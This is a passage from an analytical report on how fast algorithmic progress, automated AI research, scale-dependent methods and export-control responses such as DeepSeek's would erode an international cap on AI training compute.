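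A treaty could go further and freeze experimental compute. If we take δ = 1 for simplicity, A would then rise by a fixed amount each year instead of multiplying. If methods were improving 3× a year before the freeze, they would be about 6.5 times as efficient after five years, instead of 243 times. In the version with labour, staff growth of 1.6× a year would eventually sustain an improvement of about 1.35× a year. At that rate, a model like Grok 4 could be trained under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 21 years, instead of 5.7.

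This effect is much larger than Barnett expects, partly because it comes from a different kind of limit. He calculates which past experiments would fit under a fixed ceiling. The slowdown model assumes that each improvement needs more experimental compute than the last, so a ceiling that hardly matters at first slows progress more each year. The growth in his figures is consistent with that assumption, but researchers' growing access to chips could also explain it.

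The result also depends on freezing an amount of compute rather than a share of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory in which quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The laboratory uses half of its compute to make its models more capable, and its total compute quadruples in a year. A laboratory that started a year later could therefore follow the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A fixed limit on the share of a laboratory's chips used for research would likewise lose its effect if the total number of chips kept growing.

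### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could make research labour very cheap. If σ is 2.58, copies of an existing model might supply enough labour to make up for a shortage of experiments, but if σ is near zero, even a million copies would not help.

Whitfill and Wu reach a similar conclusion about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an increasing rate. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers while compute stays fixed. With σ above 1, an explosion is possible if the gains from extra research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With σ below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as methods improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

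AI systems that do research might also weaken the bottleneck by predicting large-scale results from small tests better than people do. The version with frontier experiments includes a factor for how well researchers can make these predictions. If a test a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu keep this factor constant, but better predictions would raise it and so increase the number of useful experiments without any new chips.

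Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of compute. A laboratory under a strict hardware cap would face roughly those constraints. The researchers' threshold is that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

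The best available evidence suggests that the actual figure is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the effect, but expect the figure to rise as AI systems take on more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

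An experiment by METR suggests that more AI labour does not always help much. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements at low cost, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Testing ideas on such a small model takes little compute, so a shortage of experiments probably does not explain the plateau. The agents seem to have run out of easy ideas, but the result comes from one task and a single run.

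Tadepalli is somewhat more optimistic about what automated researchers could achieve with fixed compute. Tadepalli's model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip can support on those tasks. In the model, research accelerates lastingly only if both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, while gains in capability alone leave the same number of automated researchers to cover more tasks.

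To sustain an acceleration, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both efficiency and capability. The capability figure measures how far automation raises the limit that human tasks place on research. The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 doublings, barely enough, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, it is 3.45 doublings, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are very uncertain and come from a period when compute and staff were growing.

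This result is compatible with the lower estimate from Cunningham and colleagues. They ask whether today's AI systems speed up research enough to sustain an acceleration, while Tadepalli asks where current trends would lead after AI had taken over nearly all research tasks.

Neither calculation shows that machine labour can replace experiments. Tadepalli's model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, not experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute but warn that, if it strongly complements AI capability, the benefit of better AI researchers could shrink as experiments run short.

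A hardware cap would make that shortage worse, because AI systems doing research would compete with their own experiments for the same chips. Better algorithms would let each chip support more of these AI researchers, but would not let it complete more runs of the largest permitted size, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes the same number of operations whatever algorithm it uses. AI researchers would become more plentiful relative to full-size experiments, and progress would depend increasingly on how much they could learn from small ones.

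Laboratories could directly measure how much compute it takes to discover better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

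## Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Some methods save a far larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, but forecasts of how quickly a cap loses its effect usually assume that a better method saves the same share in every run. If the most important methods save more at larger scales, much of the past decade's algorithmic progress came from using them in ever larger runs, and a cap would end that source of progress. The evidence comes mostly from very small models, and researchers disagree about what it means.

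### The gain as a function of compute

Researchers usually give a method's compute-equivalent gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs C FLOP to reach a certain loss, the new one needs C / f(C). A method is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same at every level of compute, and scale-dependent if it varies with compute.

The function follows from the way loss falls as compute grows. Even a perfect model could not predict every next token, so the loss has a floor. The excess above that floor typically shrinks as a power of training compute:

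- Old method: excess loss = p × C^(−a)
- New method: excess loss = q × C^(−b)

The new method reaches the same loss with C / f FLOP, so

q × (C / f)^(−b) = p × C^(−a)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (p / q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to Transformers and to LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. With the fitted values of p and q, the gain is

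f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

A Transformer therefore needs about a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth to match one trained with 10¹⁸. The measured gains are similar. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at reaching the harder level of 2.5.

A cap limits the compute used with the new method, so it helps to calculate the gain as a function of that compute too. If a laboratory trains a Transformer with K FLOP, an LSTM needs g(K) times as much compute to match it, and g(K) grows in proportion to K^(b/a − 1), or K^0.39. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute. If a new method were as scale-dependent as the Transformer, its gain would be about 11 times smaller at that cap than in a run the size of Grok 4's.

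### Accounting for a 22,000-fold improvement

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations could account for this gain.

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute training then takes. The model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer way of encoding the order of tokens reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. The schedules that control how fast a model learns made almost no difference.

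Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gives 21.7×, but the full set of changes together gave only 7.9×. The improvements overlap, or work properly only in combination. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) brings the total at this small scale to about 76×, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

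The scaling experiments suggested that the rest might come from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the only change that substantially altered the scaling exponent. A Transformer without four later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so those improvements were roughly scale-invariant. The choice of optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

A second scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide their compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised them to spend most of any increase on a larger model. With 100 times the compute, a developer following this advice would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about tenfold. Correcting this mistake saves more compute as runs grow. According to Gundlach and colleagues'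 formula, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The savings are this large only if developers had followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the gains are:

- LSTMs to Transformers: 352×
- Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data: 3.7×
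- scale-invariant changes, including mixture-of-experts designs: 2.6×

Together, these gains come to about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes give about 1,300×, and ln(1,300) is 88% of ln(3,360). A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. It could come from data, tokenisers, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

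This could make progress look steady even when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but they would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. If a cap stopped the growth in compute, the apparent improvement over LSTMs would stop too.

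### How far the results can be extended

The Transformers in the scaling experiments had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Extending the curves to 2023 means extrapolating to training runs about 65,000 times larger.

Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total when extrapolating that far. When the researchers changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. Their share was similar in an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that led the work, put that share at 91%.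 The finding that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain therefore seems more reliable than any particular total, although both depend on the same small experiments.

The LSTM baseline may also be too weak. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published very little about training large LSTMs. Better settings might raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap.

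The experiments cover only pre-training and did not test changes in data, so they leave out two likely sources of recent progress, reinforcement learning and better data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, because a model must solve some problems correctly before a developer can reward it for doing so. This is plausible, but nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might still allow models well above the point where reinforcement learning starts to work.

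Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated scale dependence. They treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The estimated gain is 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in one study and 7× at 10²² in the other. Because these estimates differ so widely, the studies are better evidence that the gain grows than of its size.

### Advances that work at any scale

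Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* whether models would keep improving if the supply of compute were frozen. They divided advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. Using published results, they estimated a gain of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts designs, both of which they classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they studied gave smaller gains, about 1.7× each for layer normalisation (a way of rescaling a network's signals) and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding the order of tokens).

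They then trained versions of nanoGPT with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each for 50,000 steps. They measured how many steps a modified model took to match the final loss of an unmodified one.

| Change | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
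| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would slow progress, because the largest gains need scale, but would not stop it, because small models also benefit from better algorithms.

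The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin. The experiments tested only two compute-dependent changes, and neither beat the unmodified model at either size. They did not test mixture-of-experts designs or compare the Transformer with an older network. One critic also objected that the experiments measured only training, while multi-query attention is meant to make inference more efficient by reducing the memory a model needs to generate text.

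The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes and short training runs are not enough to establish a trend, but the results do not show a constant gain. They support the narrower claim that researchers can improve small models without more hardware.

More importantly, the same critic pointed out that researchers first developed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention with runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. A method may be most valuable at large scale and still take little compute to find, provided that researchers can predict from small tests how its gain will grow. Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic, because researchers may overlook a method that shows a modest gain in a small test and never try it at scale.

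A recent experiment supports the critic. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) started training with a shallower network and added layers partway through, which saves compute early on, when the model is learning simple patterns. They tuned each design separately, and the gain over a standard Transformer reached 1.55× at 10²⁰ FLOP and was still growing.

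To check the trend, they trained a model with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest run used to fit their curves. Its loss matched the prediction, with a gain of 1.8×. Even this run was below 10²² FLOP, where Scher's draft agreement begins to require reports. They project a gain of 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP. On the same trend, the gain under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 2.4×, so the cap would remove little of the method's value. Scale dependence keeps algorithmic gains from undermining a cap only if the dependence is strong, as with the Transformer, or if it prevents researchers from recognising good methods in small tests.

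### Why past methods may have favoured large runs

Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence shows conclusively that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs. That seems too strong, given how small the models were, but the pattern is clear enough to need an explanation.

They first describe an extreme case. Most forecasts multiply the quality of algorithms, A, by training compute, C. Suppose instead that

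capability = min(A, C) × C

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two and both use suitable units. With C fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, changes nothing until compute grows. If real algorithms worked like this, a cap would eventually stop progress completely, no matter how many researchers or AI systems looked for better methods.

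Forethought makes a less absolute version of the argument, comparing the methods available at each scale to a pool that researchers gradually exhaust. Larger training runs open new pools. Under a cap, researchers could keep searching the existing pools but would not gain new ones.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a rival explanation, that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because training runs were growing. A laboratory planning a run ten times larger than its last one has good reason to keep methods whose gains increase with scale and drop those whose gains fade. Most methods in use would then favour large runs, even if methods whose gains fade with scale were just as easy to find. Under a cap, the laboratory would want the methods that worked best at the largest legal size, so it could return to ideas it had rejected and look for new ones.

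Some methods do work best at small scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which finds that removing poor text from the training data helps when compute is scarce but hurts when there is enough of it. The shrinking gains in Sanderson's nanoGPT tests may be another example.

Progress on small models also continued when people deliberately worked on them. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. In a rough breakdown of a similar fall in cost, Byrnes estimates that the number of operations fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, mostly because of better data. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data.

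This only partly supports the rival explanation. The small models in these experiments used far less compute than a treaty cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow, and a method that helps at 10¹⁸ FLOP may stop helping long before 10²⁴. The success of better data also does not show that researchers could find a new network design as valuable as the Transformer while working at a fixed scale.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

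An organisation could directly test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale by randomly dividing research teams into two groups with equal staff, time and experimental compute. One group would try to minimise loss in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP. The other would do the same for a run of 10²² FLOP, using smaller runs to predict which methods would work. The organisation would then train both groups' best models with several amounts of compute, from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and compare them with a common baseline.

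If good methods at a fixed scale are scarce, the first group's progress should level off early, and the second group's methods should help more as runs grow. If past researchers simply chose methods for large runs, the first group should improve training at 10²⁰ FLOP about as much as the second improves it at 10²², and the advantage of the first group's methods should fade in larger runs. The result could also fall between these two outcomes.

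A single H100 running at half its peak speed takes a little over two days to perform 10²⁰ FLOP, so a laboratory could do many of the smaller runs. But a few months of work at 10²⁰ FLOP would be uncertain evidence about a decade of work at 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating the experiment at larger sizes would show whether the answer changes as the runs approach the cap.

### What this means for a cap's lifetime

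The table applies the erosion formula to several possible rates of progress under a cap. The final column shows how long it would take before 10²⁴ FLOP was enough to train a model as capable as Grok 4.

| Assumed progress under the cap | Reduction per year | Time until Grok 4's capabilities fit |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues | 3× | 5.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× | 8.4 years |
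| Forethought's figure for a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9× | 9.7 years |
| Scale-invariant changes since 2017, with data and tokenisers | 1.5× | 15 years |
| The same changes without data and tokenisers | 1.17× | 39 years |

Forethought's figure comes from the earlier version of Gundlach's study. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, methods became about 155 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, compared with 21,400 times when compute grew as it actually did. The Transformer accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain. Unless researchers found another advance of that size, progress would be much slower.

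The last two rows leave out the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Both spread the 2.6× from scale-invariant changes over six years, and one also includes the published estimates of about 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenisers. They also leave out post-training, so the 39-year figure is almost certainly too long. A rate near 1.5× is a more reasonable guess if methods that help at a fixed scale are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues also give 1.5× as the small-scale rate implied by Gundlach's work, compared with 2.5× at the frontier.

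If the rival explanation is right, these low rates understate what researchers could achieve once they stopped preparing for larger runs. Progress might slow while laboratories changed their priorities, then rise again to somewhere closer to 3× a year. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then prevent the training of a model like Grok 4 for perhaps six to ten years, instead of fifteen or more. It would be unsafe to base a treaty on the longer figure without better evidence, because the parties might discover that it was wrong only after small clusters had become capable of dangerous training.

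Strong scale dependence would also make a breakout more dangerous. Forethought notes that a method that gives a 3× gain today might give a 100× gain with much more compute. Researchers under a cap could accumulate such methods without seeing their full benefit, and a government that then broke the cap could use them all at once. If a new method cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its advantage grew with scale as strongly as the Transformer's does, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 110 in a training run the size of Grok 4's.

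## Whether compute limits redirect research toward efficiency

A laboratory barred from using more compute can still look for ways to train a better model with the same amount. If a cap pushes many laboratories to do this, it could speed up the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. Economists have studied since the 1930s how scarcity affects invention, and Chinese laboratories have worked under American restrictions on advanced chips since 2022.

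### The theory of induced innovation

In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This is called induced innovation. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, gives the example of the spinning jenny and other labour-saving machines, which spread quickly through the British cotton industry in the eighteenth century. They spread much more slowly in France and India, where lower wages made them less profitable.

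But scarcity can also discourage invention. With fewer workers, fewer people can use a new machine, and high wages reduce the profits that would pay for developing it. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* calls these opposing forces the price effect, which favours inventions for scarce inputs, and the market-size effect, which favours inventions for abundant ones.

The elasticity of substitution helps determine which force is stronger. In the two-input model in Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014), inventors concentrate on making the scarcer input more productive if the elasticity is below 1, and the more abundant one if it is above 1. So if AI companies cannot easily replace compute with labour, a cap should direct their research toward getting more from each operation. This elasticity is for the production of AI, whereas Whitfill and Wu estimated one for research.

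Research can change direction without increasing overall. Acemoglu shows that scarcity of an input increases total innovation only if new technology makes an extra unit of that input less valuable, and reduces it if new technology makes the extra unit more valuable.

Whether a compute cap redirects AI research toward efficiency depends on how a model's value rises with effective compute, E = A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is the number of operations. If value is proportional to √E, doubling A makes an extra operation about 41% more valuable, so algorithms and compute are complements. A cap that cuts C to a hundredth of its former level then cuts the reward for doubling A to a tenth. If customers instead need a certain level of capability and will pay nothing for more, extra operations are worthless once better methods reach that level, and under a cap better methods may be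 the only way to reach it.

AI companies seem closer to the first case. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's observation that companies usually respond to more efficient training by spending more on it, because a more intelligent system is so valuable. That suggests a cap would reduce the total reward for algorithmic research. Competition might offset some of this, since better methods would be one of the few ways left for a laboratory to get ahead of its rivals.

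### Three effects of a cap

A binding cap would affect efficiency research in three ways. Laboratories would move money and staff from larger training runs to efficiency research. Researchers might have less compute for experiments, and investors might put less money into AI because they expected smaller returns.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 people working on efficiency. After a cap takes effect, 150 colleagues join them from projects on larger runs, but a fall in investment then forces the laboratory to dismiss a fifth of the group, leaving 200. The table shows research effort as a percentage of its level before the cap, using the earlier formula, in which σ measures how easily staff and experimental compute can replace each other.

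| Effect of the cap on experimental compute | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 147% | 141% | 133% |
| Falls by half | 115% | 100% | 80% |
| Falls to a tenth | 82% | 45% | 19% |

A treaty that limits only the size of each training run is closest to the top row, because researchers could keep using their chips for smaller experiments. A strict hardware cap is closer to the bottom row.

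If the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to research effort, then at σ = 1 an improvement of 3× a year would rise to 4.7× in the top row and fall to 1.6× in the bottom row. Training a model like Grok 4 under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would become possible after four years in the first case and nearly 13 in the second, compared with 5.7 years at 3× a year. A cap could therefore speed up or slow down the efficiency gains that weaken it, depending largely on whether it takes away the chips that researchers use for experiments.

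Even in the top row, better algorithms would not replace all the progress that larger runs brought. Frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year, so with methods improving 3× a year, effective compute has grown about 15× a year. If training compute were fixed, methods would have to improve 15× a year to keep up that pace.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a laboratory using restricted hardware more efficiently. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the American export controls of 2022. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many, and Sanderson and colleagues judge that it performs comparably to DeepSeek-V3 or worse.

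The number of operations is a better measure of algorithmic efficiency than chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion of them act on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times as much as DeepSeek's model. Dividing each model's total by its chip-hours gives an average speed of about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each H800 and 3.4 × 10¹⁴ for each H100, so DeepSeek's chips were no faster in practice than Meta's. DeepSeek saved chip-hours almost entirely because its mixture-of-experts design let it use about an eleventh as many parameters on each token.

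This comparison probably exaggerates DeepSeek's lead in efficiency. Llama 3.1-405B came out about five months earlier and uses all its parameters on every token, which increases the compute needed to train it. Among smaller models, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5×. OpenAI, which had no trouble buying advanced chips, trained gpt-oss-120B in 2025 with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not much more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

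### Which methods were a response to the controls

The H800's main weakness is communication between chips. Its links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that DeepSeek's engineers compensated by giving each eight-chip server eight fast connections to other servers. They also used a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets chips exchange data while they calculate, so they spend less time waiting.

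The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds that DeepSeek wrote its own code for communication between servers and reduced memory use enough to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations between chips and requires a lot of communication. With these methods, the company trained the model on only 2,048 H800s, which would have taken about 57 days.

The table separates these responses from methods that DeepSeek could have used on any hardware.

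| Method | Main saving | Origin | Relation to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations | 1991; used in large language models before 2022 | Predates them |
| ZeRO | Memory during training | 2019 | Predates them |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory during inference | DeepSeek, 2024 | Came later, but useful on any chip |
| DualPipe and custom communication code | Waiting time | DeepSeek, 2024 | Suited to the H800's slower links |

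Barnett traced the origins of 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. That share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

The controls restricted communication between chips, and DeepSeek responded by using that communication more efficiently. Its largest saving in operations came from a decades-old design. DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that engineers adapt to a particular shortage, but much weaker evidence of how many operations they could save under a FLOP cap.

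DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that chip scarcity helped DeepSeek overall. The company found more efficient methods and still wanted more chips, as one would expect if efficient methods and chips are complements.

### Studies of research direction

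*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether export controls speed up algorithmic progress through "constraints breeding creativity". The most direct evidence comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for six topics related to scarce computing power, including model compression, efficient training and running models on small devices. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese output on these topics rose relative to American output.

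But their measure compares numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research. Suppose each country produced 100 papers on compression before the controls, and that China later produced 200 and the United States 150. The measure would rise by 50 even if compression's share of each country's AI research had not changed. Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls began, which drew researchers everywhere into language models. Several of the topics also concern inference, so the increase is weak evidence about training efficiency. Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim that the controls caused it.

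Evidence of a causal effect comes from an older restriction on different goods, a 2007 US rule that limited exports to China of civilian products with military uses. The government had removed 18 product categories from its draft list and restricted the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the products removed from the list.

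The affected firms increased research and development spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Their patenting grew both in technologies related to the restricted goods and in other fields. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many patent applications related to those goods. By contrast, Chinese firms that the United States placed on its Entity List produced fewer and lower-quality patents as a result.

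The increase among suppliers is the most relevant result for AI chips, but it suggests that controls encourage China to build its own chips, not that they lead laboratories to use fewer operations. A treaty that tracked every chip factory would make it harder to respond by building more chips.

### Later Chinese models and the chips behind them

Other Chinese companies have reported cheap training. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, describes Yi-Lightning, a 2024 model from the start-up 01.AI. The company's founder said the model cost $3 million to train, compared with estimates of $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. 01.AI used about 2,000 chips and a small, carefully chosen dataset. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that Chinese laboratories had trained leading models on chips they could still buy legally, including Nvidia's H20.

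The gap between Chinese and American models also seems to have stayed fairly small. In January 2025 Hampton cited experts who put China as little as 18 months behind, and in 2026 Amodei estimated six to twelve months. Different people made these estimates in different ways, so they do not establish that the gap is closing. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks, but open-weight models include American ones.

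Chinese laboratories have continued to release strong models since then, but one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, may have been trained on advanced chips. Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained it in Thailand on GB300 servers, which contain Nvidia chips one generation newer than the H800.

If that claim is right, Kimi K3 is weak evidence of what a laboratory can do without advanced hardware. Fedasiuk also cited research by a former OpenAI employee who found that nearly every leading Chinese model had used frontier chips. The newspaper got both claims second-hand, but they are consistent with other evidence. Hampton notes that Chinese companies stockpiled chips before the controls took effect, and also smuggled and rented them.

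Where compute was truly scarce, the shortage sometimes simply held research back. Around the time OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in 2024, a Chinese laboratory was developing similar techniques but had only enough compute to apply them to videos a few seconds long.

Distillation could also make a Chinese model look more efficient than it is, because its training compute total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

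Ordinary cost pressure would have encouraged efficiency even without the controls. In written testimony to a U.S. House committee, Kyle Chan attributed the Chinese focus on efficiency to limited capital and government priorities as well as limited compute. American companies have similar reasons to save money. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds efficiency improvements, most of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and a few of about 10×.

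Export controls changed how at least one leading Chinese laboratory used its chips, but nobody has shown that the controls increased the overall rate of algorithmic progress.

### Where else the effort could go

Laboratories under a training cap could also turn to work that the cap does not fully cover. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that compute thresholds like those in the EU AI Act and President Biden's order become less useful if progress no longer depends on larger pre-training runs.

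Post-training is the most obvious alternative. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open-weight models with 1,792 versions that other developers had fine-tuned or otherwise adapted. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, and the advantage was largest for small models. Part of this advantage comes from picking the best of many attempts, and some developers may have trained their models specifically for the tests.

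Scher's draft would limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which still allows a great deal of reinforcement learning. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, generating ten tokens and training on one takes about 9.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A developer could therefore generate about a trillion tokens and train on 100 billion of them before reaching the limit.

Laboratories could also use more compute at inference. A hundred attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would take a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 running at half its peak speed performs that many operations in less than half an hour, although a model this large needs several chips to hold it. Repeated attempts help most when someone can check which answer is correct, as with a mathematical proof or a computer program. A hardware cap would limit how many users could do this at once.

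Better data is another option, as 01.AI's small dataset suggests. Developers can use existing models to select, rewrite or generate training text. Generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as Scher's draft allows for an entire training run. A treaty that did not count this compute would let a developer use almost twice the intended amount.

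Companies might also turn to different hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how well DeepSeek's models suit a system built by the Chinese company Huawei. The paper covers inference, which is easier than training to move to unfamiliar chips. Switching suppliers can get a company around an export control on Nvidia's products, but not around a treaty that counts every chip by its speed and memory. Such a treaty would give companies more reason to look for designs that inspectors undercount.

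### The jump when a cap ends

Capability could jump suddenly once a cap ends, because laboratories could apply several years of improved methods in one very large training run. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* makes the related argument that China would have both efficient methods and plentiful computing power once it could make its own advanced chips.

Suppose a cap lasts five years and methods improve 3× a year. By the end, methods would be 243 times as efficient, so a run with as much training compute as Grok 4 would have 243 times Grok 4's effective compute. At the earlier growth rate of 15× a year, that jump equals about two years of progress. It would equal about nine months if methods improved only 1.5× a year, and nearly three years if they improved 4.7× a year. The jump would be larger if the methods worked better at larger scales.

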